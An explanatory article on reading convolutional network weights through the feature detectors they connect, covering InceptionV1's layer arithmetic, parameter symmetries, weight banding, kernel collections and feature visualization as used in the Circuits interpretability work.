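# Reading convolutional weights through the feature detectors they connect

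## How a convolutional layer combines feature detectors

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, that applies the same small sets of numbers, called weights, at every position of a picture. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled examples until the network's output mostly matches the labels. The trained network classifies photographs well, but it is hard to tell from its millions of weights how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes. One method is to establish what the units at both ends of a connection respond to, and then interpret the weights between them. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI developed this method from 2018 onwards on an image classifier called InceptionV1. Following the method requires some knowledge of the arithmetic inside a convolutional layer.

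### The arithmetic of one layer

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which hold the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel. In InceptionV1, each of these grids is 224 by 224. A convolutional layer takes a stack of channels and produces another stack, usually with more channels. The first layer of InceptionV1 turns the three colour channels into 64 new ones, and by the middle of the network a layer takes in 512 channels and produces 512.

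To compute one cell of an output channel, the layer takes a small window of the input around the corresponding position. It multiplies every number in the window by a weight, adds up the products over all the input channels, and adds a constant called the bias. The window then slides along, and the layer uses the same weights to compute the next cell. Finally, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. InceptionV1, introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), applies a ReLU after every convolution.

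As a formula, the value of output channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

$$h_k(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{dx}\sum_{dy}W[dx,dy,c,k]\;a_c(x+dx,\;y+dy)\Big)$$

where *a_c* is input channel *c*, *b_k* is the bias, and ReLU(*z*) is the larger of *z* and 0. The offsets *dx* and *dy* run from −1 to 1 for a 3×3 window and from −2 to 2 for a 5×5 window. Rows count downwards from the top of the image, so *dy* = −1 means the row above the centre. (The formula assumes a window that moves one cell at a time. With a larger step, or stride, the output grid shrinks: the first layer of InceptionV1 moves two pixels at a time and produces grids of 112 by 112.)

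The weights of a layer form a four-dimensional array. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) lists its axes as relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the output channel leaves a three-dimensional block of all the weights into that channel. Fixing the input channel as well leaves a two-dimensional grid of, say, 5×5 numbers. This grid is the kernel that links one input channel to one output channel, and it is what the method interprets.

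The layer computes every cell of an output channel with the same weights, so the channel amounts to one detector applied at every position. Olah and colleagues call the channel a single neuron, however many positions it covers. A layer with 512 neurons on a 14 by 14 grid produces 100,352 numbers for each image but has only 512 sets of incoming weights to understand.

A small case can be done by hand. Take two input channels, A and B, and one output neuron with 3×3 kernels and a bias of −4. At some position the windows and the kernels are:

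```
Channel A    Kernel from A    Channel B    Kernel from B
0  2  1       1   2   1       0  0  0      -1  -1  -1
0  0  0       0   0   0       0  1  0       0   0   0
0  0  0      -1  -2  -1       3  0  2       1   1   1
```

The neuron responds to A above B at a particular position in the window. Channel A contributes 0×1 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, since everything else in its window is zero. In channel B, the 1 at the centre is multiplied by a weight of zero, and the bottom row gives 3×1 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 5. With the bias, the total is 5 + 5 − 4 = 6, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If both input windows are flipped upside down, so that A is active at the bottom and B at the top, each channel contributes −5, the total is −14, and the neuron outputs 0. If the original window instead moves up one row, A's active cells fall on the middle row of its kernel, where the weights are zero, and B's bottom row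 leaves the window. B's central 1 now falls on the bottom row of its kernel and contributes 1, so if the newly included row is empty, the total is 1 − 4 = −3 and the output is again 0.

The same pair of kernels can compute something close to "A or B" or "A and B", depending on the bias. With a bias of −4, either channel alone still produces an output of 1. With a bias of −6, neither channel is enough by itself, but the two together produce an output of 4.

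Every spatial reading of a kernel assumes that its top row weights what lies above the centre of the window and its left column weights what lies to the left. Mathematical convolution does the opposite, because it flips the kernel before multiplying. As Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook chapter *Convolutional Networks* explains, many neural network libraries skip the flip and compute cross-correlation, but still call it convolution. TensorFlow is one example. Its documentation for *tf.compat.v1.nn.conv2d* defines the operation so that the first row of the filter multiplies the first row of the image patch. Somebody who assumed the mathematical definition would read every kernel rotated by half a turn, and would mistake a neuron that responds to A above B for one that responds to B above A.

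Software libraries store the four axes in different orders, which can cause indexing mistakes. TensorFlow puts height and width first, then the input channel, then the output channel. PyTorch's *Conv2d* layer puts the output channel first, then the input channel, height, and width. Both put height before width, whereas *Visualizing Weights* puts x before y, so confusing the two conventions swaps rows and columns.

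In most of the network, a neuron's inputs have passed through a ReLU and are never negative, so a positive weight can only raise the neuron's total and a negative weight can only lower it. Positive weights are called excitatory and negative weights inhibitory, terms borrowed from neuroscience. The first layer is an exception because Szegedy and colleagues subtract the mean colour from the input image. This makes some pixel values negative, and a negative weight on a negative value raises the total.

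### InceptionV1

Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google, built the network for the 2014 round of an annual image-recognition contest and entered it as GoogLeNet. The contest used about 1.2 million training photographs from the ImageNet collection, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven copies of the network over 144 crops of each picture. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 6.67% of the time, compared with 10.07% for a single copy with a single crop. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, and much of what researchers later found inside the network relates to dogs.

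The network is small. The layer-by-layer parameter counts that Szegedy and colleagues give add up to roughly 6.8 million. The introduction to the Circuits project on Distill, an online machine-learning journal, estimates that the network has around 10,000 distinct neurons. It describes that number as large but within reach of a group effort, and proposes going through the network neuron by neuron.

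The layers have names that recur throughout the literature. Three plain convolutions come first, conv2d0 to conv2d2, and then nine composite layers from mixed3a to mixed5b:

| Layer | Grid | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 14×14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 |
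| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 |

The digit in a layer's name changes after each max-pooling step, which halves the grid's width and height by keeping only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and moving two cells at a time. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a final layer turns the 1,024 averages into scores for the 1,000 categories.

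Pooling increases the distance in the image that a kernel covers. In conv2d0, neighbouring cells of a kernel are one pixel apart. In the mixed4 layers, the grid is 14 cells wide for an image 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring cells of a kernel are 16 pixels apart in the image, and the outer columns of a 5×5 kernel are 64 pixels apart. At that distance, a kernel can detect how the parts of an object are arranged.

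Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and its index within that layer, and they can leave out the word "mixed" from the layer's name. For example, 4c:447 is channel 447 of mixed4c, and it responds to cars. The standard example in Olah's conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* is 4b:409, a dog-head detector.

Each mixed layer applies four parallel branches to the same input and stacks their output channels. The first branch is a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. The second and third branches apply 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions respectively, each after a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. This narrow intermediate stage is called a bottleneck. The fourth branch applies max-pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution.

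The bottleneck saves computation. In mixed4c, the 5×5 branch compresses the 512 channels of mixed4b to 24 and then produces 64 channels from those 24. This takes 512×24 + 5×5×24×64 = 50,688 weights, whereas 5×5 kernels running directly from 512 channels to 64 would take 819,200. But the bottleneck makes the weights harder to read, because mixed4b neurons connect to neurons in this branch through two sets of weights with a ReLU between them, rather than through a single kernel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits project, multiplies the two sets together, ignoring the ReLU, and prints the products as 5×5 grids.

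Branches also influence which neurons form where. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that all 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b sit in its 5×5 branch, although that branch has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. In mixed3a all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 neurons out of 256. Chance is not a plausible explanation of either figure. Kernel size might be, since a 5×5 branch differs from its neighbours in that respect as well as in being separate. Voss and colleagues doubt that size is the whole story: the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, yet one 5×5 branch has the colour detectors and no curves, and the other the reverse. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports specialization in the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e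 too, with similar features tending to appear in branches of the same kernel size from one layer to the next. (A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, of which few are active at once.)

### Feature detectors and circuits

A feature detector is a neuron that responds to a describable property of the image, such as a curve in a certain orientation or a floppy ear. Some properties do not correspond to any single neuron, so the definition also covers a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, which Olah and colleagues call a direction. A circuit is a set of feature detectors and the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, each connection is a kernel with a weight for every relative position.

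Szegedy and colleagues trained the network on category labels alone, which does not require the neurons in between to correspond to anything a person could name. When the Circuits work began, researchers openly disagreed about whether they do. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes interpretability researchers as divided on this question, and Olah and colleagues present the existence of meaningful features as a claim they believe, under the heading "Three Speculative Claims".

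If two neurons in successive layers each detect an understandable feature, the convolution formula describes how the network combines evidence. The activation *a_c*(*x* + *dx*, *y* + *dy*) is how strongly feature *c* appears at that position, and the weight *W*[*dx*, *dy*, *c*, *k*] is how much its appearance there counts for or against feature *k* at (*x*, *y*). The kernel connecting the two neurons is then a small map of where feature *c* should or should not be relative to feature *k*. If either neuron doesn't detect an understandable feature, the kernel still describes the arithmetic correctly, but nobody can put its meaning into words.

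In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights and built the first tools for it. Gabriel Goh, also at OpenAI, then found the first recurring pattern, in which negative weights make a neuron more specific. Nick Cammarata traced larger and deeper circuits and studied the curve detectors in detail. Olah presented the ideas in a workshop keynote in 2019, and *Zoom In* followed in March 2020. It opened a Distill "thread", a series of short articles with invited commentary from people in neighbouring fields, which continued into 2021. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues knew of no earlier work that mapped the weights between a network's hidden layers (those between the input and the output) to meaningful algorithms. In a talk at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2020, Olah said the group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around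 80% in the early layers.

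## Why a hidden-layer kernel says little on its own

Researchers often publish pictures of an image network's first-layer weights. The input channels there are red, green and blue, so each position in a neuron's window has three weights, which a screen can show as one coloured pixel, with mid-grey for zero. A neuron with a reddish strip of weights beside a greenish one responds to a border between red and green. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, has 96 first-layer neurons with windows of 11 by 11 pixels, and its designers printed pictures of all 96. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) points out that they stopped there because in the hidden layers "the meaning of the channels is lost" and non-linear steps come between the weights and the image.

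A picture of first-layer weights also shows what excites the neuron, because among all image patches of the same overall strength, the one proportional to the weights produces the largest weighted sum. The same arithmetic holds in a hidden layer, but the input there is a stack of perhaps 512 channels, which can't be displayed as a single colour image. A stack proportional to the weights would also usually need negative activations, which a ReLU never produces. In the 2020 talk, Olah says that the first layer's weights are "contextualized automatically", while for every other layer somebody has to understand the neurons first.

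### A program without variable names

*Visualizing Weights* compares reading a network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and usually discards the variable names. A reader can still see that the program adds the contents of one register (a small storage slot in the processor) to another, but not that the first holds a tax and the second a price. Reverse engineers invent names as they go. In this comparison, the weights are the instructions and the neurons are the registers.

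A wiring map of a brain shows which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can look up both, but still doesn't know what the connected neurons detect.

### Names and units

The comparison becomes exact in a very small network, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

```
t1 = max(0,  2*x1 -   x2 - 1)
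t2 = max(0,   -x1 + 3*x2 + 1)
y  = 5*t1 - 3*t2
```

For the inputs *x1* = 3 and *x2* = 2, the hidden neurons output 3 and 4, and *y* is 5×3 − 3×4 = 3. There are two ways to change the weights and biases without changing what the network computes. One is to swap the hidden neurons, moving each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10.

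| Version | First neuron: incoming, bias, outgoing | Second neuron: incoming, bias, outgoing | Hidden outputs | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1), −1, 5 | (−1, 3), 1, −3 | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | (−1, 3), 1, −3 | (2, −1), −1, 5 | 4 and 3 | 3 |
| First neuron rescaled | (20, −10), −10, 0.5 | (−1, 3), 1, −3 | 30 and 4 | 3 |

Swapping works for every input because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Rescaling works because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*. For a neuron with incoming weights *w*, bias *b* and outgoing weight *a*, this gives

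$$\frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b),\qquad c>0$$

In terms of the program, swapping renames the variables and rescaling changes their units, like switching from centimetres to millimetres.

Both operations also apply to whole channels in convolutional layers. Reordering a layer's channels means reordering the kernels on both sides of the layer, and rescaling a channel multiplies every cell of its incoming kernels by the same factor. The 64 output channels of mixed4c's 5×5 branch can be ordered in about 10<sup>89</sup> ways. The 447 in 4c:447 is therefore only the car neuron's position in a file, and a reader can infer at most its branch from it.

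*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such operations, which it calls parameter space symmetries, and traces the reordering symmetry to work from 1990. It also describes a symmetry in networks with batch normalization, a step that brings each channel to a standard mean and spread. In these networks, multiplying a channel's incoming weights by a positive number leaves the output the same without any compensating change to other weights.

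Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that reordering and positive rescaling are the only quasianalytic (very smooth) maps of the whole parameter space that preserve the network's function. Their result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks (residual networks have connections that skip layers). At particular weight settings, other changes can also preserve the function, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that make this possible. In a simple case, a neuron never becomes active, so its outgoing kernels could have any pattern without changing the network's behavior.

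These symmetries do not make the weights arbitrary in general. Rescaling removes one degree of freedom per channel, which in InceptionV1 amounts to less than 0.2% of the parameters. Both operations also preserve some properties of a kernel. Rescaling multiplies all of a kernel's cells by the same positive factor *c*, so excitatory weights stay excitatory and the spatial pattern stays the same.

Rescaling changes the size of a neuron's weights without changing what the neuron contributes. In the table, it shrinks the first neuron's outgoing weight from 5 to 0.5, making it the smaller of the two outgoing weights instead of the larger, although the neuron still contributes 15 to the total. Comparing weights from different input channels is therefore only safe if the channels have activations of similar size. Training constrains this to some extent. Deng and colleagues note that weight decay,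 a common penalty on large weights, favours a balance between a channel's incoming and outgoing weights. The product of the weights along a path through the neuron can be used without assuming similar activations, because it is 10 both before rescaling (2×5) and after (20×0.5).

### One kernel with different labels

Suppose that a kernel in a hidden layer looks like this:

```
0  0  0
0  0  0
1  1  1
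```

Without labels, the kernel shows only that activity of the input channel just below the centre of the window raises the output neuron's total. The same nine weights suggest different things depending on what the input channel detects. If it detects brightness, they are evidence that the output neuron detects something with a bright lower part. If it detects dog snouts, the output neuron may detect dog heads, since a snout sits below the middle of a face. An input channel that detects water would suggest a boat or a swimming bird, and one that detects the absence of texture would suggest an object on a smooth surface.

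Knowing what only one of the two neurons detects leaves most of the kernel's role unexplained. If the input neuron detects water, the same kernel could support a neuron for boats, bridges or the edge of a lake. If we know only that the output neuron detects dog heads, the input could be a snout, a tongue or a collar. A slide in Olah's talk lists variables with names such as *is_curve* and *is_dog*, with question marks in place of definitions. Somebody who has labelled all the neurons but read none of the weights similarly has names for them but doesn't know how they are computed from one another.

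Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that the images used to label neurons can themselves be hard to interpret, so labelling only moves the problem from the weights to the features. They are right that the method depends on the labels, and a wrong label makes every kernel attached to that neuron misleading. Moving the problem still helps, because InceptionV1 has several hundred times as many weights as neurons, and because researchers can check a neuron's label against images but have no image to compare with a single hidden-layer kernel.

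### What shows without labels

Some structure in the weights is visible before anyone has identified what the neurons detect. *Visualizing Weights* recommends a quick check that uses non-negative matrix factorization to compress all of a neuron's input channels into three factors, then displays the factors as red, green and blue. Each colour stands for a group of input channels whose weights have a similar layout, not for a colour in the photograph. For ten neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, this produces orderly patches of colour, whereas untrained weights would produce noise. The patches confirm that the neurons learned a spatial arrangement, but they don't show which features are arranged.

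Using the same display, Ludwig Schubert noticed that the weights in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 form horizontal stripes in many neurons, which he at first took for a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) also describes the stripes in ResNet50 and VGG19. A striped kernel has nearly the same weights within each row but very different weights across rows, so its output depends on vertical position and hardly at all on horizontal position.

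Petrov and colleagues suspected that banding is caused by global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions after the last convolution. The average retains how strongly a channel responded but not where. They hypothesized that banding preserves some of the spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. For example, a channel that responds only when one feature lies above another still carries information about that arrangement after averaging.

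To test the idea they built a simplified network that reliably produced bands, trained it on ImageNet, and changed one thing at a time:

- With every photograph turned by 90 degrees, the bands became vertical. This rules out a numerical fault and ties the direction to the photographs, in which up and down differ more than left and right.
- With global average pooling removed, so that the final layer received every position separately, the bands disappeared. The final layer then needed 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted.
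- With averaging along each row only, which keeps vertical position, the bands disappeared from the last layer but showed up clearly in the one before it. Petrov and colleagues had not expected this.

They then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch. Turning the photographs had the same effect in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. AlexNet, which has no pooling step before its fully connected layers, shows no bands. This is good evidence that pooling is a cause of the bands, but VGG19 and the row-averaging result show that the explanation is incomplete.

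Researchers found banding in a layer's weights without using labels, and traced it experimentally to the architecture and the data. Because banding covers almost the whole layer, it cannot distinguish one neuron from another.

### Raw kernels in bulk

If unlabelled kernels hold more information than this, large collections of them are a reasonable place to look for it. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, gathered 1,464,797,156 kernels of size 3×3 from 647 publicly available networks, trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task. They divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight, which removes any effect of rescaling. They described every kernel as a mixture of a few basic patterns and compared the distributions of these mixtures across groups of networks. A distribution does not depend on the order of the channels, so neither symmetry affects the comparison, which measures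 only shape.

Networks for classification, segmentation and object detection had similar distributions of kernel shapes, as did networks trained on most of the 16 image categories, which range from natural scenes to astronomy and seismic data. Networks trained on the medical categories differed, mainly because they contained many degenerate layers, in which most kernels are close to zero or nearly identical. The largest differences by depth were in the first and last layers. Retraining a small network from a different random start gave almost the same distribution.

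More than half of the collection's networks are ImageNet classifiers, which limits how far the result generalizes. It still supports the claim that unlabelled kernels carry little information about content. If networks trained on such different images have kernels of nearly the same shapes, we cannot tell from the shapes what the networks detect.

The collection is more useful for judging how well a network is trained. In 9.9% of the layers, more than half of the kernels had only near-zero weights. Networks that Gavrikov and Keuper deliberately made too large for an easy task had more of these empty kernels, and some of their deeper layers consisted almost entirely of scaled versions of a few patterns. Networks trained to withstand manipulated images had more varied kernels and almost no empty ones in their deeper layers.

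There is also regularity within single neurons. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) examined VGG-19, ResNet-50 and a successor of InceptionV1, and found that the kernels leading into one neuron are often multiples of a common "blueprint". The neuron then applies roughly the same spatial pattern to many input channels. The kernels differ in which channels get a large multiple and which get a negative one, and only labels can explain those differences.

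The clearest shapes come from networks with depthwise separable convolutions, which use one kernel per input channel instead of one per pair of input and output channels, then mix the results with a 1×1 convolution. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) shows random kernels from both ordinary and depthwise convolutions. The ordinary kernels appeared to have no structure at any depth, while the depthwise ones fell into about ten recognizable shapes, such as a positive spot with a negative surround, its inverse, a cross, and a pair of positive and negative halves. Most of these shapes resemble filters that neuroscientists have long used to model cells in the mammalian visual system.

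Babaiee and colleagues could assign 97% of the 7×7 kernels in one version of the network ConvNeXt V2 to such a shape, but only 57% in another network, ConvMixer. Their main method did not suit 3×3 kernels, so they sorted those with a simpler one. Their conclusion about ordinary kernels is compatible with the orderly patches in mixed4d, because they looked at randomly chosen kernels one at a time. The three-colour display combines all the kernels of a neuron, so a layout common to many of them stands out.

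Later work reduced the number of shapes further. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) replaced all 49,632 depthwise kernels of the largest ConvNeXt V2 with scaled and shifted copies of eight kernels. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. With eight random kernels, it fell to 0.09%. A smaller version trained from the start with the eight shapes frozen reached 82.7%, compared with 82.9% for the normal network with 6,624 kernels of its own.

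Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, then replaced the eight learned shapes with idealized ones from a mathematical theory of image smoothing, and got 82.5% against 82.8%. They treat a filter's scale as inessential because the weights that combine the filters' outputs can compensate for it. This is the rescaling argument again, but it holds only approximately in ConvNeXt because there is a normalization step between the two sets of weights.

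Even when all of a network's spatial kernels are known in advance, explaining them also requires knowing how the network combines channels. In the network with eight frozen kernel shapes, the 6,624 spatial kernels hold only about 1% of the 28 million parameters, and most of the other parameters mix channels. Babaiee and colleagues also trained small networks with the same eight frozen shapes on photographs of flowers and of pets. One classified flowers with 77.7% accuracy and the other classified pet breeds with 66.4%, both well above the same architecture with ordinary training. These two networks recognize different things with identical spatial shapes because they combine different channels with different weights, which a catalogue of kernel shapes does not record.

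## Finding out what the neurons at both ends detect

The Circuits researchers label a neuron mainly by finding out which images activate it. They build artificial images that activate it, look through photographs that also do, and draw test images to check particular ideas about what it detects. These kinds of evidence fail in different ways, so a label is more reliable when they agree.

### Building an image that excites a neuron

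Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, searches for the input image that gives a neuron the largest output. Training changes a network's weights to suit the images, whereas feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) states the problem as

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathcal{L}(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

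where *x* is the image, *L* is the quantity to maximize, *R* is a penalty on unnatural images, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For a whole channel, *L* is usually the average activation over all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used this channel objective for most of their images.

The problem generally has many local maxima, so researchers climb towards one of them in small steps. Leaving the penalty aside, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

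$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial x}$$

where *η* is the step size. The procedure is:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and average the channel's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the average would rise if that value increased.
4. Change all the pixel values slightly in the direction of the gradient.
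5. Repeat from step 2. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps.

For a first-layer neuron at a single position, the gradient equals the neuron's weights as long as the neuron's total is positive. Each step adds a small multiple of those weights to the image, so the noise gradually turns into the familiar first-layer picture. In a hidden layer, the gradient also depends on which earlier ReLUs are active for the current image, so the network has to run again at every step.

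Without a penalty or some other constraint, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but does not occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Part of the cause seems to be pooling and strided convolutions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. There are several remedies:

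- Researchers can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This suppresses genuine edges along with the noise.
- They can transform the image at random before each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment then stops raising the average reliably.
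- They can restrict the search with a learned model of natural images. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is then unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the model of images.

Optimizing the image as a sum of waves, rather than as pixels, also helps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, and got better pictures faster. They could not tell whether this only sped up the search or also led to different images. A newer method, MACO, aims to keep the result close to natural images by fixing the strength of every wave and optimizing only its phase, meaning where its crests fall. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO. *VITAL* (2025) presents a later method meant to produce more understandable pictures, and includes examples where it fails on two networks.

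Olah and colleagues argue that a feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the picture is there to make the neuron fire more. This is its main advantage over photographs, which also contain things that merely accompany what excites the neuron. But the penalty and the transformations also shape the picture, and the stronger they are, the more of its content may come from them.

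### One picture and several facets

Gradient ascent ends at one image, but a neuron may respond to several kinds of image. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimizes several pictures together and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each picture, it computes a table *G*, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is large when both are active at the same positions. The term compares these tables for every pair of pictures *a* and *b*:

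$$G_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}h_i(x,y)\,h_j(x,y),\qquad C=-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

Here vec flattens a table into a single list of numbers. Each fraction is close to 1 when two pictures combine channels in the same way, so maximizing *C* favors pictures that combine channels differently.

This changed the label of neuron 4a:143. Its ordinary visualization has two eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse versions have no eyes, and one has upward curves, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur. However, the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details because it pushes the images to differ. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give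 eyes as one example.

### Photographs and drawings

To find a neuron's dataset examples, researchers run the network on a large collection of photographs and sort them by the neuron's activation. The examples show what the neuron responds to in practice, including things an optimizer might miss, but they are weak evidence about what in a photograph causes the response. For example, *Curve detectors* labels 3b:379 a detector of curves in one orientation. Many of the photographs that activate it most are of clocks, which have curved rims, so somebody who looked only at those might call it a clock detector.

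The highest-ranked images can also mislead, because a neuron could respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. *Curve detectors* therefore samples the whole range, including totals that the ReLU would set to zero. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases. Its strongest activations come from clear curves in the expected orientation, and its weak ones come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Totals near zero mostly come from straight lines or images with no arcs, and the most negative totals come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the expected orientation.

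Nick Cammarata then sorted over 800 of these images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But strong activations are rare, and most of the images he labelled as curves produced weak activations or none. *Curve detectors* therefore also weights each activation level by its size and frequency. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The article attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, but 55% is modest for a neuron with such a simple label, and the figure depends on one person's judgement of images for one neuron.

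Photographs rarely vary in just one property, so the researchers also altered photographs and drew images of their own. When they rotated photographs that excite one curve detector, its activation fell and that of the detector for the next orientation rose. This showed that the neurons in the family detect rotated versions of the same feature. Drawn curves of the right orientation and curvature raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corners became rounder. This suggests that the detectors respond to curvature and not just to suitably oriented edges.

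The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes could shift the response by several standard deviations. Drawings can only test properties that somebody has thought of and can draw, so they suit curves better than animals. Olah and colleagues suggest testing for dog heads by rendering a 3D model from different angles.

### Neuron 4b:409

In the 2020 talk, Olah uses 4b:409 to show how to combine these kinds of evidence. The photographs that excite it show dog heads. But it might detect only snouts, with the rest of the head visible because the neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, is large. Or it might detect a kind of fur that grows only on dogs' heads. The activation at one position is a single number, so we can't tell from it which part of the photograph caused it.

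| Evidence | If it detects heads | If it detects snouts | If it detects head fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | Dog heads | Dog heads | Dog heads |
| Feature visualization | Snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head | Snouts, with no need for eyes | Fur, with no facial arrangement |
| Head with its parts rearranged | Weaker response | Little change if the snout is intact | Little change |

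The photographs cannot separate the three labels, because we would expect the same photographs under each. The feature visualization can, because it shows a snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement. Olah concludes that the neuron detects "something more like a dog head". Olah's caution is reasonable, given that 4a:143 also looked like a dog-head detector in its first picture. The arrangement of the parts is better evidence than the presence of eyes, since neither a snout detector nor a fur detector would need that arrangement. Diverse visualizations or the rearranged head in the last row would test the label further.

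### Pictures as variable names

Once the Circuits researchers have studied a neuron, they often represent it in diagrams by its feature visualization. Olah calls the picture more memorable and informative than a label like "4b:409". *Visualizing Weights* calls such pictures "automatic variable names", because software can generate them without anyone choosing a word. In the comparison between a network and a compiled program, the picture replaces an arbitrary register number.

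The researchers do not claim that a feature visualization captures all of a neuron's behaviour, and a good variable name does not describe everything a program does with the variable either. Their earlier paper *Feature Visualization* warned that the technique "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a single picture may show only one of them.

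The roughly 3,000 neurons that Olah's group understood quite well in 2020 were unevenly spread across the layers. The group understood 80% of the neurons in early vision, the first five layers (conv2d0 to mixed3b). Those layers have 1,056 neurons, so 80% is about 850. In the later layers, the group understood about 2,150 of roughly 9,000 neurons, or about one in four, so most neurons in the layers that detect heads and cars had no confident label.

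The group also judged for itself what counted as "understood", and the effort behind that judgement varied. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, although they say they grasped the basics at first glance.

Later work automates some of the labelling. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matches neurons to a list of text concepts and discards neurons that match none of them well. In the last layer of a ResNet50, it assigned 146 neurons to dogs, 34 to insects, 32 to food and 31 to birds. This scales far better than inspecting neurons by hand, but it can only return labels on the list.

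### Whether the pictures help people predict a neuron

If a feature visualization conveys what a neuron detects, people who see it should be able to predict how the neuron responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

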